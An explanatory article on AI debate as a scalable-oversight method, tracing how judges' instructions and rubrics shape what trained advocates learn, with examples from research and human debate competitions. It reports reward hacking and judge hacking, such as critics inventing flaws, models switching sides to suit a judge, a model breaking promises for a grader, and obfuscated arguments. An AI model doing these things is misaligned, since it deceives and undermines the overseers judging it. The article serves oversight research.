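# How judging instructions and rubrics shape what competing AI advocates learn to say

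## How does a judge's verdict teach an AI advocate what to say?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or another AI system, who decides which one won. Researchers developed this method of supervising AI for questions that a supervisor cannot settle alone. For example, someone who cannot check a long proof may still be able to follow an argument about its weakest step. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

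Debate was originally intended for training AI systems, though it can also help a judge reach a better answer on a single occasion. In training, the judge's verdict becomes a score, and a training procedure adjusts the systems to produce more of whatever scored well. An advocate is any model that is rewarded for getting the judge to rule in its favor. The judging instruction is the text that defines winning for the judge. It may be a single sentence or a rubric, which splits the decision into separate criteria and usually gives each a weight. Verdicts depend partly on this text, so it indirectly affects what the advocates learn to say.

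### The debate game of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the training method while at the AI company OpenAI. The simplest version of their game has five parts:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
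5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The fourth step needs an instruction for choosing the winner. Irving and colleagues worded it in two similar ways, with the win going to the agent who gave "the most true, useful information" or who said "the most useful true thing".

Irving and colleagues illustrated their proposal with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge favours it until the first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only one line of attack and reply, not everything relevant to Alaska and Bali, and relies on each agent to have picked the strongest move available. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".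 If that holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

The mathematics behind the proposal shows how much weight the judge carries. To analyse perfect play, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a function H, which reads the question q and the agents' statements and returns 1 or 0. In a debate of two statements, the first agent chooses x and the second replies with y. The first agent can force a win exactly when

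∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some opening statement survives every possible reply. Truth enters this formula only through H. A different H makes different openings survive, much as a different scoring rule in the board game Go would make different moves worth learning. A judging instruction in ordinary language is an attempt to specify H to a judge who may not read it as its writer meant it.

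In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues said that judges should reward an agent that admits ignorance, provided it can defend the admission against its opponent. Judges should punish statements that the opponent exposes as misleading. They should also accept that one refuted point can lose a debate even if the agent's other points stand, a rule Irving and colleagues expected some people to find unintuitive. Each instruction affects what an agent should say to win. Without the first, for instance, an agent that does not know the answer does better to guess. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that when play is imperfect, behaviour "depends critically on the human judge and the instructions", and they doubted whether judges would always set aside their existing beliefs.

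### Proposers, critics and consultants

In many later experiments, one advocate, the proposer, offers an answer, and the other, the critic, assesses or attacks it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used this arrangement for mathematics problems, and its critic gained only when the judge ruled against the proposer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the critic agree or disagree, so both advocates could win or both could lose. Only the first arrangement is a debate in the strict sense of a contest where one side gains what the other loses, and only the second can reward a critic for agreeing with a correct answer.

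Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one advocate argues to the judge with no opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after hearing a human consultant. With AI advocates, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, a difference too small to mean anything. The comparison also depends on who picks the consultant's side. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early case of debate training, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues instead let the consultant defend the answer it had produced, reasoning that forcing it to argue for a falsehood makes consultancy look artificially weak.

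Training requires a very large number of verdicts, and human ones are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an AI judge, a language model that reads the answer or the arguments and returns a verdict or a score. They measure how often the judge is right by comparing its verdicts with the ground truth, meaning the known correct answer, on tasks that have one. Kenton and colleagues kept the ground truth out of the reward in their main debate runs because debate is meant for tasks where no such answer exists.

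Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge that accepts a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge that rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. This describes the effect on the proposer, but when the critic gains whatever the proposer loses, rejecting a right answer also rewards the critic for an objection that should have failed.

### From verdict to reward

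A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next fragment of text according to learned probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model produces several attempts, something scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of text more likely. Nobody has to write a good answer for the model to copy. The score is called the reward, and when an AI judge supplies it, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

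Kenton and colleagues turned verdicts into rewards by having the judge vote eight times on each exchange. The proposer's reward was r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r, apart from penalties for such things as exceeding a word limit. If six of the eight votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge itself never changed during training, so it stayed prone to the same mistakes, and the advocates had another chance to come across them with each batch of problems.

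Prompting a model to debate doesn't change its learned probabilities. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a prompt that casts the model as an expert debater, forbids it to concede, and makes winning its primary objective. A model given that prompt will argue hard, using whatever it has already learned about persuasion, but it has no way to learn that this particular judge is swayed by, say, a confident tone. An advocate trained on that judge's verdicts can learn this without being told, because the judge gives its confident attempts higher scores.

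The prompt and the reward can also conflict. Kenton and colleagues prompted some critics to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the reward for defeating the proposer had more influence, and late in training those critics rarely conceded.

### One solution, four critiques, two instructions

The arithmetic of training shows how a change of instruction reaches the critic. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

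A proposer has solved a mathematics problem correctly, and a critic writes four alternative critiques of the solution. In the first, the critic concedes that the solution is right. In the second, it makes a fair but minor point, such as that the proposer could have justified a step more fully. In the third, it alleges a specific error that does not exist. In the fourth, it complains vaguely that the solution is incomplete. For each critique, an AI judge votes eight times on whether to accept the solution, and the critic's reward is the share of votes that reject it.

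Many training procedures subtract the average reward of the attempts made in the same situation from each attempt's reward, so that only better-than-average attempts become more likely. For critique i, the result is rᵢ − r̄, where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average. The average is 0.125 when the judge is told to rule on the final answer, and 0.4375 when it is told to rule on completeness and rigour.

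| Critique | Rejecting share, final answer | Minus mean (0.125) | Rejecting share, completeness and rigour | Minus mean (0.4375) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.4375 |
| Fair minor point | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.0625 |
| Invented flaw | 0.25 | +0.125 | 0.5 | +0.0625 |
| Vague charge of incompleteness | 0.125 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.3125 |

Under the first instruction, training reinforces only the invented flaw, because that critique loses by less than the others, six votes to two. Under the second, training reinforces the vague charge five times as strongly as either the fair point or the invented flaw, which now tie. The critic saw the same problem and wrote the same four texts in both cases, so the difference in what the critic learns comes only from the judge's instruction.

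The concession falls below the average in both columns. The critic is rewarded only when the solution is rejected, and conceding never persuades anyone to reject it, so conceding can never be rewarded. Rewording the instruction changes how strongly training discourages this kind of honesty, but the critic will gain from conceding only if the reward rule itself changes.

The change of instruction also affects the proposer's reward, which averages 0.875 across the four critiques under the first instruction and 0.5625 under the second. The proposer would therefore have more to gain under the second instruction from spelling out every step, which would leave less room for the charge of incompleteness.

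The invented flaw's advantage in the first case is 0.125, the value of a single vote, so one lucky vote could produce it. Training averages over many problems, which tends to cancel out luck but not a consistent weakness in the judge. The example also leaves out incorrect solutions, where an accurate account of the real error might well earn the most under either instruction, so what a critic learns overall depends on the mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Some procedures also divide by the spread of the rewards after subtracting the mean, which changes the size of each push but not its direction.

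### Three routes from wording to behaviour

The example shows one way the wording of a judge's instruction can change how an advocate behaves. The wording changes the verdicts, the verdicts change the reward, and the reward changes the model. This can happen even if the advocate never sees the instruction. It happens only in training, and slowly, because the advocate has to produce a behavior by chance before a reward can strengthen it.

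Advocates may also read the judging instruction, or a description of the judge, and adapt immediately. The debaters' prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) states that unanswered arguments count as conceded and that the judge will ignore speaking style. A model given this prompt has reason to answer every opposing point, even in its first debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether four prompted models adapt to a judge. They established which side each model favoured on 145 questions of morality and opinion, then described a judge whose character conflicted with that view and asked the model which side it would like to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when given no description of the judge. The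 judge who decided the debates had no such character and was instructed to stay objective, so the models were adapting to the description alone. Because the description covered the judge's personality rather than judging criteria, the experiment does not show that a line in a rubric would move an advocate as far.

A model can also hold beliefs about its judge when it has no description of the judge to read. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on fabricated documents about the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The models had no opponent. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and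 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown as reinforcement learning went on. If trained debaters develop in the same way, training on verdicts would also make them respond more strongly to what they believe the judge prefers.

The third route is through the judge, who may not follow the instruction as written. The written criterion is what the instruction tells the judge to base the decision on, and the applied criterion is what the judge's verdicts reward. In the invented example, the written criterion of the first instruction was the correctness of the final answer. The solution was correct, so every vote against it was a mistake, and the judge made these mistakes most often when the critic alleged a specific error. The applied criterion was something like correctness, but with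 solutions marked down when the accusations against them sounded precise.

An AI judge's verdicts can stray far from its rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of the rubric items used to mark answers to health questions, but left the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the rubric should have reversed its verdict each time. Their judge did so for 16.8% of the answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another. The judge was a small model of an older generation, and stronger judges may do better. Another small model wrote the reversed items, some of which may have been unclear even after a manual check. Still, the result shows that changing a criterion does not necessarily change the reward.

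Training pushes an advocate toward the applied criterion, because that criterion determines its reward. Reward hacking occurs when an advocate raises its reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure, and judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors. The critic in the example that learns to invent flaws is a judge hacker, though it need not represent the judge or intend to deceive. An advocate that is only prompted has just the written criterion to follow. Where the two criteria differ, prompted and trained debaters can behave quite differently before the same judge, so a trial with prompted models may not show what training will produce.

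## Why is it not enough to tell the judge to pick the side that is right?

The simplest judging instruction is to vote for the side that is more likely to be right. The 2018 instruction to reward the most useful true statement is close to this. But a judge who cannot check the answers has to vote partly on what they already believe about the advocates. During training, those beliefs can decide verdicts that should depend on the arguments.

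Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in 2020 with the example of adding up a long list of numbers. Two advocates state different totals, and the judge has no time to add the list. In the debate the designers hope for, the first advocate backs its total by splitting the list in half and giving a subtotal for each half. If the subtotals add up to a wrong total, at least one of them must be wrong too. The opponent picks that half and asks for another split. After ten splits, a list of 1,024 numbers has shrunk to a single number, which the judge can check against the list to see which advocate was telling the truth.

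Demski doubted that a sincere judge would give the advocates any reason to debate like this.

### What a sincere judge rewards

Early in training, both advocates say more or less random things, so both totals and most of the subtotals are probably wrong. When the opponent exposes a false subtotal, a sincere judge learns that the first advocate made a mistake, but not that the opponent's total is better. The verdict is still close to a coin toss, so the opponent gets very little reward for exposing errors.

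The advocate who answers first can take the correct total, which leaves the other with a wrong one. Late in training, a judge who has seen this many times will expect the first answer to be right and vote for it whatever the advocates go on to say. The first advocate then has nothing to gain from splitting the list, because each subtotal gives the opponent something to attack and a bare total wins anyway. It learns to state its answer and refuse to explain it. Once it can win without explaining, the reward no longer does much to keep its answers correct.

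The experimenter can partly fix the latter problem by asking only yes-or-no questions and assigning the sides, or by hiding from the judge which advocate answered first. Demski accepted that assigning sides would help a lot. But allowing only yes-or-no questions limits what people can ask, since many hard questions have no clear yes or no answer, and the advocates may end up arguing about what the question means.

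### Two stricter rules

A judge could instead follow a fixed rule that every claim stands unless the opponent refutes it or it is plainly false, much as in school and university debating. This gives an advocate a reason to state subtotals, because unanswered subtotals count in its favor. But the advocate also gains by making more claims than its opponent has time to answer, and by saving its weakest claim for the last turn, when the opponent can't reply.

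*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a mathematical study of the debate game, describes a related tactic. A dishonest debater can keep making plausible but misleading arguments that take a long time to disprove, until the judge loses patience and goes with a first impression. Some questions also favor the false side from the start. If the true answer depends on K separate facts, the honest debater has to reveal all of them, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning any. If the debate has room for fewer than K facts, the honest side may be unable to prove its case.

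Demski also considered a rule under which the first advocate to state a provable falsehood loses. This makes every checkable statement a risk. An advocate with the right total but a careless error in one subtotal would lose to an advocate with the wrong total and no subtotals, so both learn to make as few checkable statements as possible.

Similarly, under the 2018 proposal's rules, one refuted point can lose a debate. Irving and colleagues needed this rule because it lets a short debate stand in for an enormous tree of possible arguments. They saw a difficulty with conclusions that rest on several pieces of weak evidence, since such a conclusion may still hold after one piece is refuted. They thought experiments would have to show whether such debates work.

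### What should a judge conclude from silence?

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied to Demski that the judge's conclusion should depend on how much of the debate was left. If no turns are left, the judge makes a best guess after reading what both advocates wrote. If N turns remained and nobody challenged a statement, the judge should assume that the advocate who made it could have defended it for N turns. When an advocate challenges a statement, the remaining turns go to that statement.

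This gives the advocate who adds the numbers a reason to show subtotals. If the opponent neither challenges them nor offers its own, the judge presumes that they are defensible, and that advocate wins. If the subtotals are false, the opponent gains by challenging them. Making a wild claim on the last turn no longer helps, because the judge doesn't presume that a claim is defensible when nobody had time to challenge it.

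Christiano granted that the assumption would be false early in training, when advocates miss challenges they should make. Even at the end of training, the lack of a challenge would show only that neither advocate expected to gain much from making one. He considered how much a judge can infer from a claim surviving N turns to be an open question, and the central one for research on debate.

Demski also worried that an advocate could support its claims in a circle, or with a chain of reasons longer than the debate, so that no challenge reached anything the judge could check. Christiano answered that a judge at the end of such a chain would still be unsure, and that this doubt should carry back to the original claim. His more ambitious hopes for debate depended on whether most large arguments can be broken into pieces that a person can check. They did not settle that question, and Demski remained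 skeptical.

Christiano also did not think that the exact wording of the instructions was holding debate back at the time. His team was telling its judges to assume that both answers were reasonable. Under that instruction, an advocate whose arguments were simple enough to settle in the available time usually won.

### Rules built from failed debates

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes tests of judging rules at OpenAI in late 2019, with human experts standing in for the AI advocates. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, the other defended a wrong one by any available means, and a judge with little physics tried to tell which debater was honest. The goal was for judges to be right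 more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The team worked mostly in-house and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win. Their evidence is therefore a series of particular failures rather than a measured success rate, and they trained no AI advocates.

At first the debaters wrote freely and the judge picked a winner. Even intelligent, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. The judge struggled to keep track of which questions still needed answers, so debaters could avoid questions without being penalized.

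Barnes and colleagues responded by dividing the debate into rounds. In every round, each debater supports their own position with two to four short claims and then lists objections to the other's claims. A debater can either challenge an objection or concede it, in which case it becomes part of that debater's own argument. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the final round wins the whole debate.

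In their example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight. They then argue over whether there are five primes up to 10 or four, and finally over whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one. A judge who would not have counted the primes up to 20 can easily settle this last question.

The judge is told to decide whether the claim together with the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim on its own, and does not have to say whether the claim is true. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) explains a similar choice in a later version of the rules. Whether a statement is true can be unclear, as with "The King of France is bald" when France has no king, but a judge can still say which of two answers is better. A debater can also mislead with claims that are each correct, so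 the later rules let the honest debater contest whether the claims together support the answer.

A debate may end early because no challenged objections remain, and the judge then has to decide what the concessions mean. Under the 2019 instruction, the judge should assume that the judge would probably have accepted any conceded objection if the debaters had argued it out, and that there are no other obvious objections the judge would have accepted. This is close to Christiano's advice about silence.

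Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this instruction was "not a correct description" of what the judge should infer. A debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, and the opponent may have reason to concede a bad one. Suppose, using invented figures, that an objection has a 20% chance of success. The honest debater would win 80% of the time by contesting it, but 85% of the time by conceding it and relying on the rest of the debate. The honest debater should therefore concede, and the judge will wrongly presume that the objection was sound. Advocates trained under this instruction could learn to raise weak objections that are too risky for their opponents to contest.

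The judge also had to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A debater the judge caught lying or misleading should lose, and anything both debaters accepted counted as true. Looking for a lie is easier than weighing two whole arguments. This instruction resembles the rule that the first provable falsehood loses, but a debater cannot escape it by saying nothing, because each round requires supporting claims.

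In training, both advocates will often be dishonest. Barnes and colleagues argued that honesty would still be the best strategy, provided that it beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They were less sure that a model would find it. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, an advocate gains nothing by becoming somewhat less dishonest. Demski identified much the same difficulty in the early stages of training.

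Once the debate narrowed to single claims, dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguous wording. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice that remains. The ice alone does come to displace more water, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases, which it does not. The dishonest debater meant the ice alone when challenged on whether displacement increases, then switched to the ice and air together when challenged on whether the water spills over. The honest debater could rarely make this switch clear in 250 characters.

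The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument later came under attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. If it covers the ice alone, the spill does not follow, and if it covers both, the claim about sinking is false because the air has escaped. The debater may ask several times and show the judge the most useful answer, so the opponent also risks being caught in an inconsistency. The judge sees only the answers a debater quotes, so the rest of the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

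Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team devised substitutes, such as going back to an earlier round when a debater's answer came as a surprise. Language models are easy to copy, and Barnes cited this in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan as a reason not to judge AI debate by the dismal record of political debate. But cross-examination also rewards an advocate for staying consistent with its own earlier copies while being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no stable solution and could produce strange behavior in training.

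A judge who is right every time can still teach dishonesty by rewarding overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge always picks the debater whose figure was closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

The remedy is to change the reward. Advocates should earn a score that reflects how much probability they gave to the truth, and training should raise their average score instead of their number of wins. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains about 0.02 on the honest one when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average, that is a loss of about 0.09:

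0.98 × ln(0.9999/0.98) + 0.02 × ln(0.0001/0.02) ≈ −0.09.

### The best rule may not describe the right answer

Economists had studied a similar problem before anyone proposed AI debate. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked how a listener should decide between two speakers. The listener cares about five facts, or "aspects", each of which favors one speaker or the other. The right verdict goes to the speaker with at least three aspects in their favor. The 2⁵ = 32 possible states of the world are equally likely. Only the speakers know the state, and the listener has time for just two arguments.

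Suppose each speaker makes one argument, and the listener tries to pick the side with more support. In 30 of the 32 states, both speakers have something true to say, so the listener hears one argument for each side. If the listener gives every tie to the same speaker, the verdict is wrong in 15 states, whichever speaker that is. Tossing a coin also leads to 15 wrong verdicts on average.

Glazer and Rubinstein found a rule that makes only three:

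| First speaker's argument | The second speaker wins only by answering with |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Aspect 2 |
| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or 4 |

The first speaker adapts by choosing an argument that the opponent cannot answer in the required way. Suppose aspects 2, 3 and 5 favor the first speaker. Opening with aspect 3 would lose, because the opponent can answer with aspect 4. Opening with aspect 2 wins, because the only acceptable answers are 3 and 5, and the opponent has neither. The listener hears only one argument from the winner but can infer the other two because the opponent did not give an acceptable answer.

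The rule makes three mistakes. The first speaker wins undeservedly when only aspects 1 and 2 favor them, by arguing aspect 1, and also when only aspects 3 and 4 do. When aspects 1, 3 and 5 favor the first speaker, they lose despite deserving to win, because the opponent has an answer to every opening. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that no rule for two speakers with one argument each can make fewer than three mistakes. If only one speaker talks and needs any two favorable aspects to win, there are ten mistakes. The best rule for a single speaker makes four.

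A listener who only wanted to be right could follow the rule sincerely, even though it looks arbitrary. Aspects 1 and 3 do not defeat each other, although every aspect counts equally toward the right verdict. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later explanation of the model, Glazer and Rubinstein consider the case where the first speaker argues aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3. If both are playing their best strategies, four states remain possible and three of them favor the first speaker, so the verdict the rule requires is also the one more likely to be right.

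Sincere judging can also lead to worse results. Glazer and Rubinstein describe another stable arrangement, in which the speakers go through their favorable aspects in numerical order and the listener draws the correct conclusions from what they skip. This arrangement results in seven mistakes. In both arrangements the listener votes for the side more likely to be right, so telling the listener to do so does not determine which arrangement occurs.

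A good rule can also be hard to put into words. Suppose the aspects are five cities, two of them in the Far East. If a rule for two speakers can use only the terms "Far East" and "not Far East", the best one requires the second speaker to answer a city with another from the same group. That rule makes seven mistakes, while the rule in the table makes three.

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a single speaker who can lie and a listener who can check one fact. In one example, an employer has time to call only one of an applicant's two previous employers. Each job has a rating from 1 to 5, and the employer wants a total of at least 7. Every applicant will claim to qualify. The best policy is to hire anyone who can point to a job rated 5, which gives the wrong result for five of the 25 possible pairs of ratings. It turns away applicants with ratings of 3 and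 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and it hires those with 5 and 1 or 1 and 5. Hiring anyone who can point to a job rated 4 or higher would give six wrong results. The employer needs an average of only 3.5 but has to ask for a 5, because applicants will always point to their better job.

These models make assumptions that AI debate breaks. In the 2001 model, speakers can make only true arguments, while an AI advocate can invent evidence. In the 2004 model, the speaker can lie, but the listener gets one check, which is always accurate. Both models assume that the listener applies the rule exactly, which an AI judge may not do. They also assume that speakers work out their best strategy at once, whereas training finds strategies gradually and may miss the best one.

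The assumption that speakers know everything relevant matters most. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a variant of their debate that never reaches the wrong outcome. One speaker lists three aspects supposedly in their favor, and the other wins by proving that one of them is not. This combines the presumption that unrefuted claims stand with the rule that a single falsehood loses. Requiring a list prevents the first speaker from avoiding refutation by staying silent. But the variant works only because the second speaker always knows which item on the list is false.

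### Arguments too large to check

Barnes encountered a case where that knowledge was missing while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Ignoring friction, both had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the team's rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

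Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains a few errors among many steps, and neither advocate knows where the errors are. For example, mathematicians know that the huge number RSA-2048 is not prime, but nobody had found its factors when Barnes and Christiano wrote. The dishonest advocate claims that it has no factor smaller than some number X and none larger than X. The honest advocate knows that one of these claims must be false, but to always tell which one as the range narrowed, it would have to be able to factor the number.

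An advocate can build such arguments with a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the advocate chooses a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true. The advocate then defends each assertion with two more of the same kind. Ten rounds of this produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assertions, of which one is false. An opponent who can only guess which one it is has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

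When the judge assumes that unrefuted arguments are sound, arguments whose mistakes are hard to find will win more often, and training will reinforce them. Barnes and Christiano could apparently construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

Telling the judge to distrust long arguments creates the opposite problem, because a dishonest advocate can then answer a correct argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out were also long. Two had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Whether a complicated argument is correct or flawed, the judge sees one advocate call it reliable and the other doubt it without being able to say where it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano found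 no judging rule that could distinguish the two cases. They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are short enough to search for errors or that would still hold if a few steps failed.

Later work tried to change the debate game instead. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can use obfuscation to force a draw in earlier versions of debate, and it calls for a reward that makes this tactic lose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, said that how to do this was still an active area of research.

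Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of debate with unequal roles in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true, rather than looking for the false one. The prover must then choose a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the example of F and A, the estimator can give each opening claim a probability of 50%. The prover does not know which one is true either, so it cannot reliably say which figure is wrong, and it no longer benefits from building an argument that nobody can check.

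Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover uses. For an honest prover to win, its argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims it rests on do not greatly change the conclusion. (They have since corrected an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.) The judge will reject a correct argument that depends on many delicate steps if the prover cannot find a more stable one. In their example of a programmer submitting code for review, the prover would need to supply enough tests that the case for the code does not depend on any single test. The theorem is about idealized players, and they did not train any models with it.

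## How do the judging rules of human debate competitions change what debaters say?

Student debaters usually argue for a side they did not choose, and the judge's vote decides whether they win. Competitions have worked this way for decades under many different judging rules, so they offer some evidence of how a rule affects what advocates say. Most of that evidence is rule books and testimony from coaches and former debaters, and few researchers have measured the effects.

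### The ordinary intelligent voter

At the World Universities Debating Championships, four teams of two learn their topic 15 minutes before the debate, and each debater speaks for seven minutes. The most persuasive team wins. The championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* requires judges to assess persuasiveness by imagining themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter". This voter reads newspapers in depth but not technical journals, has no view on the topic yet, and sees through fallacies. Judges therefore cannot justify rewarding a rabble-rousing speech by saying that an ordinary voter would have fallen for it.

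The voter's limited knowledge affects what debaters can usefully say. According to the manual, mentioning the "Laffer curve", an economists' diagram of tax rates and revenue, amounts for most people to "making some clever sounding noises". Judges should discount an unexplained reference even if they understand it, so a debater who wants credit for the idea has to take time to explain it.

Speakers get no credit for the number of arguments they make, or for speaking well without giving reasons. Judges also must not penalize a speaker for ignoring the manual's advice, such as its suggestion to label each point. Labels usually help judges follow a speech, but if judges gave marks for them, debaters would have a reason to label weak arguments too.

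WSDC's *Judge Training*, based on the 2023 world championships for school students, gives 40% of each speaker's mark to content, 40% to style and 20% to strategy, which covers choices such as how to divide the time and which issues to address. But judges first decide which team won the most important issues, and then give scores that agree with that verdict. If the totals favor the other team, they revise the scores. A debater therefore cannot count on polished delivery to make up for losing the most important issues.

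WSDC also forbids judges to add anything to the debate. In one of its examples, a team claims the UK produced a million electric cars last year, and the other team does not object. A judge who knows the true figure is 39,000 may not reject the argument for that reason. Judges also may not mark down an argument because of a rebuttal that nobody made, or supply a step that a speaker left out.

Leaving opponents to challenge false claims protects teams from the judge's private opinions and gives them a reason to check each other's facts. But a team can also win with a false claim if its opponents miss the error. Judges at the university championships have a little more freedom, because they can reject a claim that plainly contradicts common knowledge or is wildly implausible.

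### Why policy debaters talk so fast

A judge who adds nothing to the debate still has to decide how to treat unanswered arguments. In American policy debate, two teams of two argue about a proposed government policy. Judges keep detailed notes of the arguments and replies, known as the flow, and many treat an argument that the other team "dropped", or left unanswered, as conceded. The *General Debate Judge Guide*, for example, says judges should treat dropped arguments as valid even if they personally disagree. Demski considered much the same rule for AI debate.

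A calculation with invented figures shows why this rule rewards speed. Suppose two debaters have eight minutes each, an argument takes 60 words to state, and a reply takes 80. Each debater can talk at 150 words per minute, roughly conversational speed, or at 300.

| First speaker's pace | Second speaker's pace | Arguments made | Answered | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
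| 300 | 150 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 150 | 300 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 300 | 300 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Each speaker does better by talking fast, whatever the other does, because more of their own arguments go unanswered. So both talk fast, and ten arguments go unanswered instead of the five that would have gone unanswered at normal speed.

The rule also changes which arguments are worth making. An argument that takes ten seconds to state and thirty to answer is useful even if it is weak, because the opponent must spend the time or concede it. In its next speech, the first team can abandon the arguments its opponent answered well and build its case on the ones its opponent didn't answer.

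Suppose each of the ten dropped arguments in the last row deserves a tenth of the credit of a sound one. Together they deserve the credit of one sound argument, but a judge who treats them as conceded gives the team credit for ten. Judges at the university championships give an unanswered argument no more credit than it deserved when the speaker made it, so a team gains much less by making arguments faster than its opponents can answer them.

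The order of speeches in policy debate adds to the pressure. In *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a former high school debater writes that the negative team, which opposes the resolution, gives two speeches in a row, and the affirmative team then has one short rebuttal to answer them. In high school, the affirmative team has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of argument.

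The same former debater puts the usual pace at about 300 words per minute. Glen Frappier, director of debate at Gonzaga University, told The Spokesman-Review in 2025 that it was probably 350, and that debaters had worked out in the 1970s that talking faster let them say more. *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment* (Corbit, 2017), a dissertation critical of the practice, mentions 450. These are practitioners' estimates, not measurements.

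Cheshier, a debate coach, wrote that a fast opponent can leave a debater with fifteen major arguments to answer instead of the usual five or six. Cheshier thought that debaters should practice making the same arguments in fewer words instead of matching the opponent's speed. They could then speak noticeably more slowly than the opponent and still cover everything.

It is less clear that speed wins debates. Researchers tested whether tournament success was associated with fast speech, large amounts of evidence or heavy use of jargon, and found no support for any of the three. The judging rule could still be why debaters talk fast, because if nearly everyone at a tournament already does, speed will not separate the winners from the losers.

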